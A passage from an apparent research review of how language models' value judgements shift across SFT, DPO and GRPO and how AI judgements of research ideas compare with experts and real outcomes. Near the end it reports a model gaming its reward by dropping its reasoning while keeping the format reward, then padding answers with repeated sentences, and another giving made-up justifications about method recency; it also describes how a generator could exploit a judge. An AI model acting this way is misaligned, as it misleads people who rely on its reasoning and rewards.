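Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full probability distributions. Amplification persisted on all five paths but was lower, and it fell most for SFT alone. This check has a similar problem, because it compares the model's distribution with the survey answers of the two groups, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, a model that gives that option 60% is 5 points from Democrats and 15 points from Republicans. The difference of 10 points equals the full distance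 between the groups, so the alternative score is also 1, even though the model has again reproduced a 60% mixture exactly.

The models' confidence is better evidence of amplification for the training paths that include DPO. Liu and colleagues measure confidence from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option is certain. After training on a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone but ranged from about 0.7 to more than 0.9 for the three paths with DPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.7 means giving one of them a probability of about 95%, so DPO had produced nearly certain answers from divided data. For SFT alone, much of the measured amplification could come from the counting method, though a user who always receives the most probable answer would still see one-sided results.

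When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, agreement followed the mixture almost exactly, and most of the amplification disappeared. Reasoning made them choose one side firmly on each question, with confidence close to 1 for every mixture, but it brought the overall split of their choices closer to that of the data.

The order of the options raises a more basic doubt about whether the models had learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options but kept the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in place, changing the mixture usually shifted agreement in the opposite direction from before. A model that had seemed to learn Democratic opinions now tended to choose Republican ones. It had probably learned partly to prefer high or low numbers, since survey options often run in order from one end of a scale to the other. Reversing the options also affected three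 ordinary instruction-following models, whose answers differed from those under other versions of the prompt on about half the questions.

### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training can remove a preference, starting with 11 versions of Llama whose Democratic agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT removed the preference in every case, and each model ended up giving between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. SFT mostly replaced the old preference with whatever the new data contained.

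DPO preserved more of the old preference. Models trained on balanced data stayed close to where they had started, and models that started at an extreme needed a clear majority of answers from the other side before they agreed equally with both sides. This fits the results for Qwen in *Value Drifts* better than those for Llama, which went from mostly neutral to mostly opposing answers on abortion after DPO. But the preferred answers in that experiment all came from one side, so training pushed the model much harder than a balanced mixture would.

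GRPO can fail completely to change a preference, because a model learns only from differences between the answers it generates. If all eight answers choose the Republican option, they receive about the same reward, and none is far enough above average to matter. A Llama model that had learned only Republican answers in SFT kept a clear Republican preference even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were usually the hardest to reverse. When DPO came first, 4 to 8 of each model's 11 starting versions could not reach equal agreement under any final mixture.

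The path with the least amplification, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, therefore also preserved most of an earlier preference. Its amplification score was low because the final data had little effect, but a developer could easily take the score as a sign that those data had produced a balanced model.

Models with the same final agreement score can also respond differently to pressure depending on their scores at earlier checkpoints, so testing only the final checkpoint would miss the difference. Liu and colleagues added an instruction telling each model to ignore the question and give the other group's answer. Among models that were neutral after two training stages, those that had also been neutral after the first stage changed 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had started with a clear preference changed only 5% to 7%. Each group contained only two to four models, but models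 with three training stages showed a similar difference (38% against 1% to 4%).

### Preferences that pass to another model

Developers often train a small student model on answers written by a larger teacher. Liu and colleagues tested whether students also pick up the teacher's opinions when the questions don't involve opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three tests, on general knowledge, school mathematics or resolving ambiguous sentences. They then trained students from three model families on those answers.

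Students of the two teachers differed in the expected direction, whether the researchers grouped the results by training path, subject matter, pair of groups or student model. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 percentage points on average, but their students' scores differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, or between 2% and 9% of the difference between the teachers.

Learned habits about option numbers could explain some of the transfer from the sentence test, which also used numbered options. In that test, teachers chose the first option from 13% to 95% of the time, though it was correct about half the time. This explanation works less well for the general-knowledge questions, which used letters, and for the mathematics problems, which required written solutions. One round of such training is unlikely to change a student's values much. It could still matter if developers repeat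 it over many generations of models, but Liu and colleagues tested only one generation.

### Coherent preferences and biased reward models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints of one model. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices. A single set of utilities explained the larger models' choices better, and those models less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted utilities also implied that some models valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from other countries.

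A model's preferences can be coherent without being close to human values. A model that always valued one nationality's lives above another's would be perfectly coherent, while a representative group of people might well produce cyclic preferences. The models also differed in much more than their stage of training, so the result can't show that a single model's preferences become more coherent, or less human, as it is trained.

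Critics have questioned whether such choices reveal stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that survey-style measurements of models' cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. Forcing a choice also produces an answer when the model has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and treated a model as indifferent if its choice changed with the order. This prevents a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a strong preference, but it assumes that inconsistency reflects indifference rather than a failure of the measurement. The reversals that Liu and colleagues found with survey questions show that this assumption can greatly affect the results.

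Reward models have value biases, which a policy could acquire in training. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions about what is good or bad. Models built for similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently, and the rankings depended on whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Some models also gave troubling scores to words for particular groups of people. One-word answers are very different from the text reward models usually score, so it is uncertain how large these biases are in ordinary training. But a developer who changes reward models may also change which values the policy learns, even if both models do equally well on a standard benchmark.

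### Distance from what people value

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from people around the world but did not compare the models' answers with those people's opinions, so their results can't show whether the models moved closer to or further from human valuations. Researchers making that comparison would also have to choose which human valuation to use as the standard, since people may hold firm opinions on immigration and still want a chatbot to stay neutral.

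Comparing a model with public opinion can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the answers people want from an assistant. Suppose that during SFT a model's answers go from 45% supportive, 30% neutral and 25% opposed to 15%, 68% and 17%, and that public opinion is 40%, 20% and 40%. If we measure distance as the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match, the model's distance from public opinion grows from 15% to 48%. But if people want an assistant's answers to be 10% supportive, 80% neutral and 10% opposed, the model's distance from what they want falls from 50% to 12%.

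Liu and colleagues compare models with people using only the most common answer in each group, so an answer that 51% of Democrats choose counts the same as one that 90% choose. An agreement score of 0.5 means that a model agrees with two groups equally often. That may be a sensible goal for party politics, but it is a poor goal on a question where one group lacks relevant information and would change its answer after hearing the evidence.

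Mazeika and colleagues used a standard somewhat closer to considered judgement. They trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who deliberate on public questions. However, language models played the citizens, so the standard itself consisted of AI systems' value estimates.

A more direct test would be to ask a representative sample of people what they think about each question and how they would want an assistant to answer it. The same people would then read the main arguments on both sides and answer again. This would cost less than tracing overoptimisation with human raters, who must judge new outputs at every checkpoint, because researchers could compare one set of human answers with every checkpoint of every model. If 100 people answered each of the 550 questions in *Value Drifts*, the study would need 55,000 responses to each version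 of a question, however many checkpoints it covered.

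## How AI judgements of research ideas compare with those of experts

A laboratory that uses a language model to choose between research ideas needs the model's estimates of their value before anyone has run the experiments. At that stage, the closest thing to a standard for judging those estimates is the opinion of experienced researchers, who often disagree with each other. Several recent studies have measured how closely models agree with such researchers.

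### Finding judgements that researchers share

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team kept or wrote 45 questions. For each one, Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals and graded them to narrow the set to 20. An AI agent with some human guidance picked the final three, favouring variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals.

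Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the resulting 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so that researchers deferring to their partners could not directly inflate the agreement.

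The researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely more than chance, and on 49% afterwards. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Each of those two figures comes from about 70 comparisons, so the standard error of the difference is about eight points, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from the discussion itself.

The conversations were more informative about why researchers disagree. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or not known of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements,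 but not those about how much novelty should count.

For the final test, the team kept pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time, but this estimate is fairly sensitive to the selection, ranging from 70% to 82% when surplus pairs were dropped at random instead of by the team's rule. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model could also score lower by disagreeing with that person's taste.

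### Most models score near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight companies. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. Chance is 50% and the researchers scored 77%, so by the measure used earlier for pairwise agreement, Fable 5 covered 10 of the 27 points between them, or 37%. But each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and luck could account for much of the ranking. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The actual scores averaged 52% and were spread about as widely as scores from guessing would be.

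Fable 5 may still be an exception. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. Both increases involve the same pairs, so they are not independent evidence. On the 52 pairs that included none of the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. That is too few pairs to rule out either that Fable 5 was guessing or that it matched the researchers.

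Which model does best also depends on the instructions. In the main test, models had to predict a particular researcher's choice. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% on this, but 62% when told to give its own judgement.

Fable 5's results differed greatly between pairs written for the same question and pairs written for different questions.

| Pairs of proposals | Number | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden | Researchers |
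|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for different questions | 74 | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| Written for the same question | 18 | 31% | 47% | 82% |

When two proposals addressed the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they had been instructed not to. Fable 5 classified the models' explanations as relying mainly on the question in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these same-question pairs by 17 points on average. The 69% accuracy on pairs from different questions is encouraging, but it is the best figure from a split of the data that the team examined after testing the models, and hiding the questions lowered it to 61%.

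Another comparison suggests that the models weighed the proposals' qualities differently from researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or newer. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers' choices correlated more strongly with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51), so the models could recognise something that researchers valued, but they gave it almost no weight in their own choices.

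The scores may also be lower because Opus 4.6 had already removed most of the proposals it considered weak, so the test contained few that a language model could easily reject. A judge might agree with researchers more often on unfiltered proposals, but that would not make it useful for the harder choice between those left after filtering.

Giving models the scoring instructions and examples of the researchers' earlier judgements raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, but lowered that of Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often applied crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a given researcher seemed to like. A few hundred judgements in a prompt may be too few to learn from, and ten researchers can't supply many more.

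### Ratings from thousands of scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings on a much larger scale. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and had language models propose hypotheses to explain it. They sent five of the hypotheses to the preprint's author, who rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

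The team gave the same instructions to three LLM judges from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the literature. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. A judge couldn't predict some of the remaining variation from the idea alone, because some scientists rate more harshly than others. Two who think equally well of an idea might give it a 4 and a 6.

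Comparing two ideas rated by the same scientist removes this problem. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 such pairs, excluding ties, and tested how often automated judges picked the idea the scientist had rated higher. The table also includes reward models that the researchers trained. Some of the table's comparisons are approximate because the results for the trained models cover single fields.

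| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each idea separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing between two ideas | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| o4-mini with search, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini with search, choosing between two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
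| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

LLM judges that rated ideas separately often scored below 50% because they gave both ideas the same rating, which counted as wrong. Their ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores changed this only slightly. When they had to choose between two ideas, their accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%. Bao and colleagues put little trust in these higher figures because reversing the ideas or rewording the question could change the answers considerably. In *TASTE*, swapping two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes a consistent preference for one position, but it can't make up for a judge's lack of knowledge.

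The three general-purpose reward models in the study scored between 47% and 55%. Models from the Skywork family had done much better on ordinary preference data, so skill at ranking chatbot answers did not carry over to ranking scientific hypotheses.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the scientists' choices. They used the Bradley–Terry formula with an added margin, so that a large difference in a scientist's ratings required a large difference in the model's scores. If a scientist rated two ideas 7 and 4, and the margin weight is 1, the model must score the first idea 3 points higher just to reduce the penalty to 0.69, the penalty for equal scores in the ordinary formula.

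In biology, the trained model reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Bao and colleagues report an average improvement of 14 points over the strongest baselines. The improvement is smaller if the comparison includes the LLM judges that chose directly between two ideas. The best of these judges was eight, three and six points behind the biology model, respectively, although its results also covered other fields.

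The gains also required a lot of data. A model trained only on chemistry, which made up 3% of the papers, scored 48% for feasibility on chemistry pairs, while one trained on all four fields scored 59%. Some of what a model learns from one science apparently helps it judge ideas in another, although training on a single field works slightly better where there are many ratings.

The trained model's prompt included the scientist's own ideas to represent their perspective. This makes sense for an assistant that serves one scientist, but the model may have partly learned to measure how similar a hypothesis is to what that scientist already believes. Testing a simple formula that ranks hypotheses by this similarity alone would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from the similarity.

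How close the trained model comes to human performance is also uncertain. Each scientist judged hypotheses for their own paper and nobody else rated the same ones, so the data contain no direct measure of agreement between experts. Bao and colleagues instead estimated this agreement at 61%, using conference reviews of 26,731 papers. They conclude that their model has reached the consistency of peer reviewers.

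The calculation treats the first reviewers of papers A and B as one composite judge and the second reviewers as another, then counts how often the two judges prefer the same paper. But the first reviewers of two papers are usually different people. If A's reviewer is harsh and B's is lenient, the composite judge may prefer B even if A is better.

For example, suppose each score is the sum of a paper's quality, the reviewer's harshness and random error, and that all three follow normal distributions with the same spread. Two people who both read both papers would then agree on 67% of pairs, because each person's harshness affects both scores equally and cancels out. Composite judges would agree on only 61%. The trained model has the easier task, since it predicts how one person ranked two ideas.

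The material also differs, since conference reviewers read whole papers with methods and results, mostly in computing, while the scientists read hypotheses of one to three sentences in other fields. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure should be below the upper limit of human agreement and describe it as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed. A model that exceeds it has learned something from the ratings but may not judge as well as a second biologist would.

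*TASTE* has a milder form of the same problem. Its 77% combines scores from different researchers, because often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 of 92 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. The gap between Fable 5 and experts could therefore be larger than 17 points.

### Experts favour ideas like their own

Scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard because they seem to favour hypotheses similar to the scientist's own. Bao and colleagues measured this similarity with a score on which identical texts get 1. Scientists rated their willingness to adopt a hypothesis about 0.26 points higher when its similarity score was 0.2 higher, even after the researchers controlled for its rated novelty, feasibility and probability.

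Scientists also rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. This need not be a bias, because scientists have often tested their own hypotheses and may know that a similar one is likely to be true. Their extra willingness to adopt similar hypotheses is harder to explain this way, because the calculation already accounts for how probable they thought each hypothesis was. Familiarity may explain it, or scientists may have the equipment and skills to pursue a familiar idea.

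The two groups of experts also seem to value different things. In the survey, a one-point increase in rated probability raised willingness to adopt by about 0.31 points, while a one-point increase in novelty raised it by 0.12. The safety researchers in *TASTE* tended to choose proposals that models rated as more novel and less tractable. These measurements are not equivalent, since the scientists in the survey rated novelty themselves, while language models rated it in *TASTE*. Still, a judge trained on biologists who prefer probable hypotheses could be a poor guide for a field where researchers want surprising ones.

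### What models propose when they choose

A model's own proposals also give evidence about its taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models search literature published up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals based on it. The researchers then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people published in 2026, in four areas of computing: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research.

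They measured the overlap in citations and in ideas. For citations, they divided the number of sources both documents cited by the number cited by at least one of them. If each document cites 20 sources and they share 8, the overlap is 8/32, or 25%. For ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and marked which headings matched. Rarer matches received more weight. If half of all papers share their problem with a similar paper, a matching problem has a weight of 1. If only one in 16 shares its approach, a matching approach has a weight of 4.

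The researchers set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The models' proposals reached about 26% of this level on citations and 18% on ideas. The proposals matched papers on problems and motivations much more often than on approaches and plans. In machine learning systems, for example, the best set of proposals from Llama 4 Scout matched 12% of the papers' problems and 1.3% of their approaches, while the papers matched each other on 28% of problems and 4% of approaches.

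The human level is a demanding comparison because researchers working in 2026 could respond to new models and results that appeared after the literature available to the models ended. The researchers also wrote between 1,136 and 5,188 documents per area, while each set of proposals contained 300. This difference in size explains only part of the gap, because when Zhong and colleagues expanded some sets of proposals to the size of the human ones, matching levelled off well below the human level.

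Matching is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest matching rates and the highest average rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Perhaps general proposals overlap with many papers because they specify little. Zhong and colleagues describe matching as agreement with what a community chose to do, which may not be what it should have done.

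### Were the unmatched ideas overlooked or weaker?

An AI proposal that resembles no 2026 paper could be a good idea that researchers missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 192 documents without telling them which were AI proposals and which were human papers. Half the documents came from pairs that matched an AI proposal with a human paper, and the rest had no match. Each document received two reviews, and the scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

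| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers, matched | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| AI proposals, matched | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers, unmatched | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals, unmatched | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The ratings for feasibility and expected success partly support this conclusion. For expected success, the gap between papers and proposals was 15 points among matched documents and 26 among unmatched ones. The overall ratings do not support it, because proposals scored about 11 points below papers in both groups.

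The 11-point increase in the gap for expected success could also be partly noise. Each group contained 48 documents, so if scores typically varied by 20 points around their group's average, the standard error of the increase would be about six points.

Reviewers also labelled the document as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals, compared with 39% of reviews of human papers. A reviewer who expects AI proposals to fail may give them lower scores for expected success. The human papers had another advantage because they described research that people had completed and chosen to release. Researchers could have abandoned ideas that proved impractical, but the models' proposals had not been filtered this way. A fairer comparison would use human proposals written before the work began, including proposals for projects that later failed.

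An informal trial by Baig and colleagues came closer to that design. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals, which they had chosen from 40, in the first round of a real selection process for research projects. The selectors did not notice that an AI had written the proposals. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last.

The unmatched proposals received low ratings on average, but some may still be excellent, and a laboratory looking for overlooked opportunities needs only a few. The reviewers' predictions of success could also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues note that in earlier work, model-written ideas lost some of their initial advantage over human ones once researchers carried them out.

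### Choosing what to do next

Researchers also have to decide how to continue a project that has already produced results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, built 80 such choices from 19 machine learning papers. Eight models saw a project's goal, hypotheses and results, then chose between a next step that the project's researchers had recommended as future work and one from the future work of a similar paper.

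Each model answered each question twice, once with the options in each order. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. They chose the alternative both times in another 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining cases, their choice changed with the order. Trehan and Chopra repeated the questions that had produced a stable preference for the alternative, using four different wordings, and most of those preferences persisted.

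These disagreements with the authors are not clearly mistakes. Authors may mention a direction because it is easy to describe or because a reviewer asked about it. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on some of the same questions and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because each person saw the options in only one order. Someone with an independent 61% chance of picking the authors' direction each time would pick it both times in only 37% of cases.

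High agreement would not prove good taste either. A rule that always chose the option worded more like the project's description would have picked the authors' direction in 80% of cases, more often than any of the models, even though it doesn't measure whether research is worth doing.

The models often shared preferences. On 27 of the 80 questions, at least three consistently chose the alternative. They sometimes favoured scaling up or generalising a result over improving the method or applying it, although the study did not adjust for how often each kind of choice was available. Combining the models' votes would not remove a preference they share.

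### Agreement at a single point in training

Only the judge trained by Bao and colleagues had learned from the experts whose judgements it had to match. The other models in these comparisons agreed weakly with the experts. Training on expert ratings improved agreement, but none of the four studies shows whether the improvement would last. Baig and colleagues compared different models released at different dates, so their results can't show whether any one model drifted. Bao and colleagues tested their judge on hypotheses like those it had learned from, and did not then train a model to write hypotheses that the judge would score highly. The judge's accuracy could fall during such training, as accuracy did in the three-answer example.

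A direct test would be to optimise a hypothesis-writing model against the trained judge and ask scientists to rate its hypotheses at several stages. With 400 pairs at each of two stages, the standard error of the change in agreement would be about three and a half points, so a ten-point fall would be clear. The scientists in the survey took about 15 minutes on average to rate five hypotheses, which provide four pairs of the kind used in training. At that rate, 400 pairs would take about 25 hours, and ties would increase that time.

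New ratings would still miss errors that scientists share with the judge. Suppose the hypothesis-writing model's reward is the sum of the judge's scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, and that the judge has learned the scientists' rating habits accurately. In the survey, an increase of 0.3 in similarity to the author's own hypothesis went with about 0.95 fewer points for novelty, but 0.69 more for feasibility and 1.03 more for probability. The sum rises by 0.77, so the model could increase its reward by giving each scientist hypotheses closer to their own. The scientists would probably approve, and their agreement with the judge could stay high. Researchers would have to test the hypotheses to find out whether they were any good.

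## Tests of AI and human valuations against later outcomes

Chess players can check their valuations of positions against the result of each game. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared its valuations with human chess knowledge at successive checkpoints in its training.

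AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value estimate, the expected result of the game. A search through possible continuations then improves on the network's first choice of move. Training brings the value estimates closer to the results of the games. Training doesn't use human valuations, so any resemblance to them has to come from the game itself.

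### Piece values in chess

Beginners learn to count a knight or a bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated the same values from the results of AlphaZero's games against itself, played at one second per move. The estimates were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. This is good evidence that generations of human players had the values about right. The small differences could change which side of a close exchange looks better. A rook and a pawn are worth the same as a bishop and a knight by the beginner's numbers, but a quarter of a pawn more by AlphaZero's. An average difference that small matters little in practice, because a piece's value also depends on the position and the stage of the game.

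AlphaZero had to learn to value some features of a chess position correctly. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value estimates from human chess concepts at different points in a million-step training run. Early in training, the balance of pieces was the main predictor. Piece mobility and king safety became important only relatively late.

The researchers also compared AlphaZero's network with Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. They tested how well a linear formula could recover Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's internal activity. The formula recovered little of the score during the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps it accounted for more than 75% of the variation, and the fit levelled off at about 128,000. AlphaZero had therefore moved towards human chess knowledge during training, although recovering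 a concept from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Stockfish's more detailed assessment of material imbalances became harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, which fits earlier observations that AlphaZero treats such imbalances differently.

Some differences in score that could look like disagreements in chess judgement came from how the systems were designed. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the recovered score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 of those where the recovered score was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to predict them.

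When AI and human valuations of a chess position really differ, playing on from the position shows which is better. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level when it uses search, so if it gives up a pawn for mobility and keeps winning, the pawn was worth giving up. But a club player might lose from the same position. A result therefore tests a valuation only for the kind of player who carries out the plan. The success of a research idea likewise depends on who carries it out.

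AlphaZero's training also relied partly on its own estimates. In 80% of its games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, and the program played the other 20% to the end. If the network wrongly rated some type of position as lost, those complete games could reveal the mistake. A newer version of the network started playing the games every 1,000 steps, so the results always came from positions that a recent policy had reached. AlphaZero gets these up-to-date judgements from the rules of chess, but developers who train a policy on human preferences have to pay people for them.

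### Predicting which method will work

An experiment can similarly check part of a research idea's value, though it takes far longer than a game. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used already published experiments. Each item in their test describes a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and two methods that one paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, but leaves out the results. The winner is the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. Student annotators checked the items over four rounds, as the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

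Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 1,585 pairs of methods, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2024. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers from before the cutoff. It picked the better-performing method in 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% without the fine-tuning. Training it to write out its reasoning first brought no improvement.

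These percentages measure something stricter than ordinary pairwise agreement. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that always picks the method listed first would score 0%, one that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that chooses arbitrarily but keeps its choice when the order is reversed would score 50%. All three would score 50% on the ordinary measure, which equals the strict score plus half the share of pairs on which the model changed its answer.

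The strict scores don't show that the untrained models were no better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe them that way. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 30% of pairs, its strict score of 52% would correspond to an ordinary score of 67%. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning could then have come from greater consistency rather than better judgement.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority choice was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 27 (60.0%), but the researchers identified those experts from their results on the same pairs, which inflates that score.

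The system led by seven pairs, or 15.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference would be about ten points if the two results were independent. The results show fairly clearly that the experts found the task very hard, but much less clearly how far ahead of them the system was.

Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 69% agreement in a group of five, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts apparently shared some opinions, but these did not help them predict which method would do better. They may have shared a preference for mathematically complex methods, since Wen and colleagues found that experts were often misled when the more complex method was the worse one.

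The system tended to pick methods with certain features. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that the system might be more likely to pick, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the winning method had more of the feature, and on 68.5% of the remaining pairs. One of the largest gaps, 80.6% against 62.0%, was for methods tailored to specific domains or tasks. Specialisation may be a legitimate clue, because specialised methods may often work better. However, the researchers suggest using the system as a reward model for a program that generates ideas, and such a program could learn to make every idea sound specialised.

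The system was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons (63.6%) between a new idea and an existing method. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new idea won. If the existing method won 21 of the 33, always choosing it would have been just as accurate.

### Smaller models and other fields

A much smaller model can learn to make these predictions, but it is less accurate outside the field it was trained on. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict which method scored better on a given benchmark. The table gives its accuracy under the same strict rule.

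| Model | Language tasks (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Trained to give only an answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to reason first, best version on new material | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing on the new material, so it must often have chosen between methods by their position. Training largely corrected this, and the trained models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of the language pairs.

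Mule and colleagues kept the ideas in the training and test sets separate, but both sets came from the same years and largely the same leaderboards, so the 77.1% does not measure an ability to predict the future. The pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, came from papers published in 2024 or later. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 15 points on these pairs, which suggests that they were harder. The accuracy of the model trained to give only an answer fell by 31 points, so much of what it had learned probably applied only to language tasks or to the period it had trained on.

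Mule and colleagues' small model scored at best 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. The small model did well for its size, particularly as it had no summaries of related papers, but it did not match the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77% on a slightly different selection of pairs.

The training also illustrates how little we can infer about a model's reasoning from a correct answer. In one version, the model earned 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one, with smaller rewards for using the required format. Partway through training, it stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward. The researchers added a penalty for answers shorter than 600 characters, and the model began repeating the same three or four sentences before its prediction. The final version still scored 72.7% on the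 language pairs.

Another version of the model began to justify its choices by claiming that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. The experimental results could correct the model's predictions, but training did not check its explanations. Those explanations could easily mislead someone who reads them to decide whether to trust a prediction.

### Ideas before and after the work

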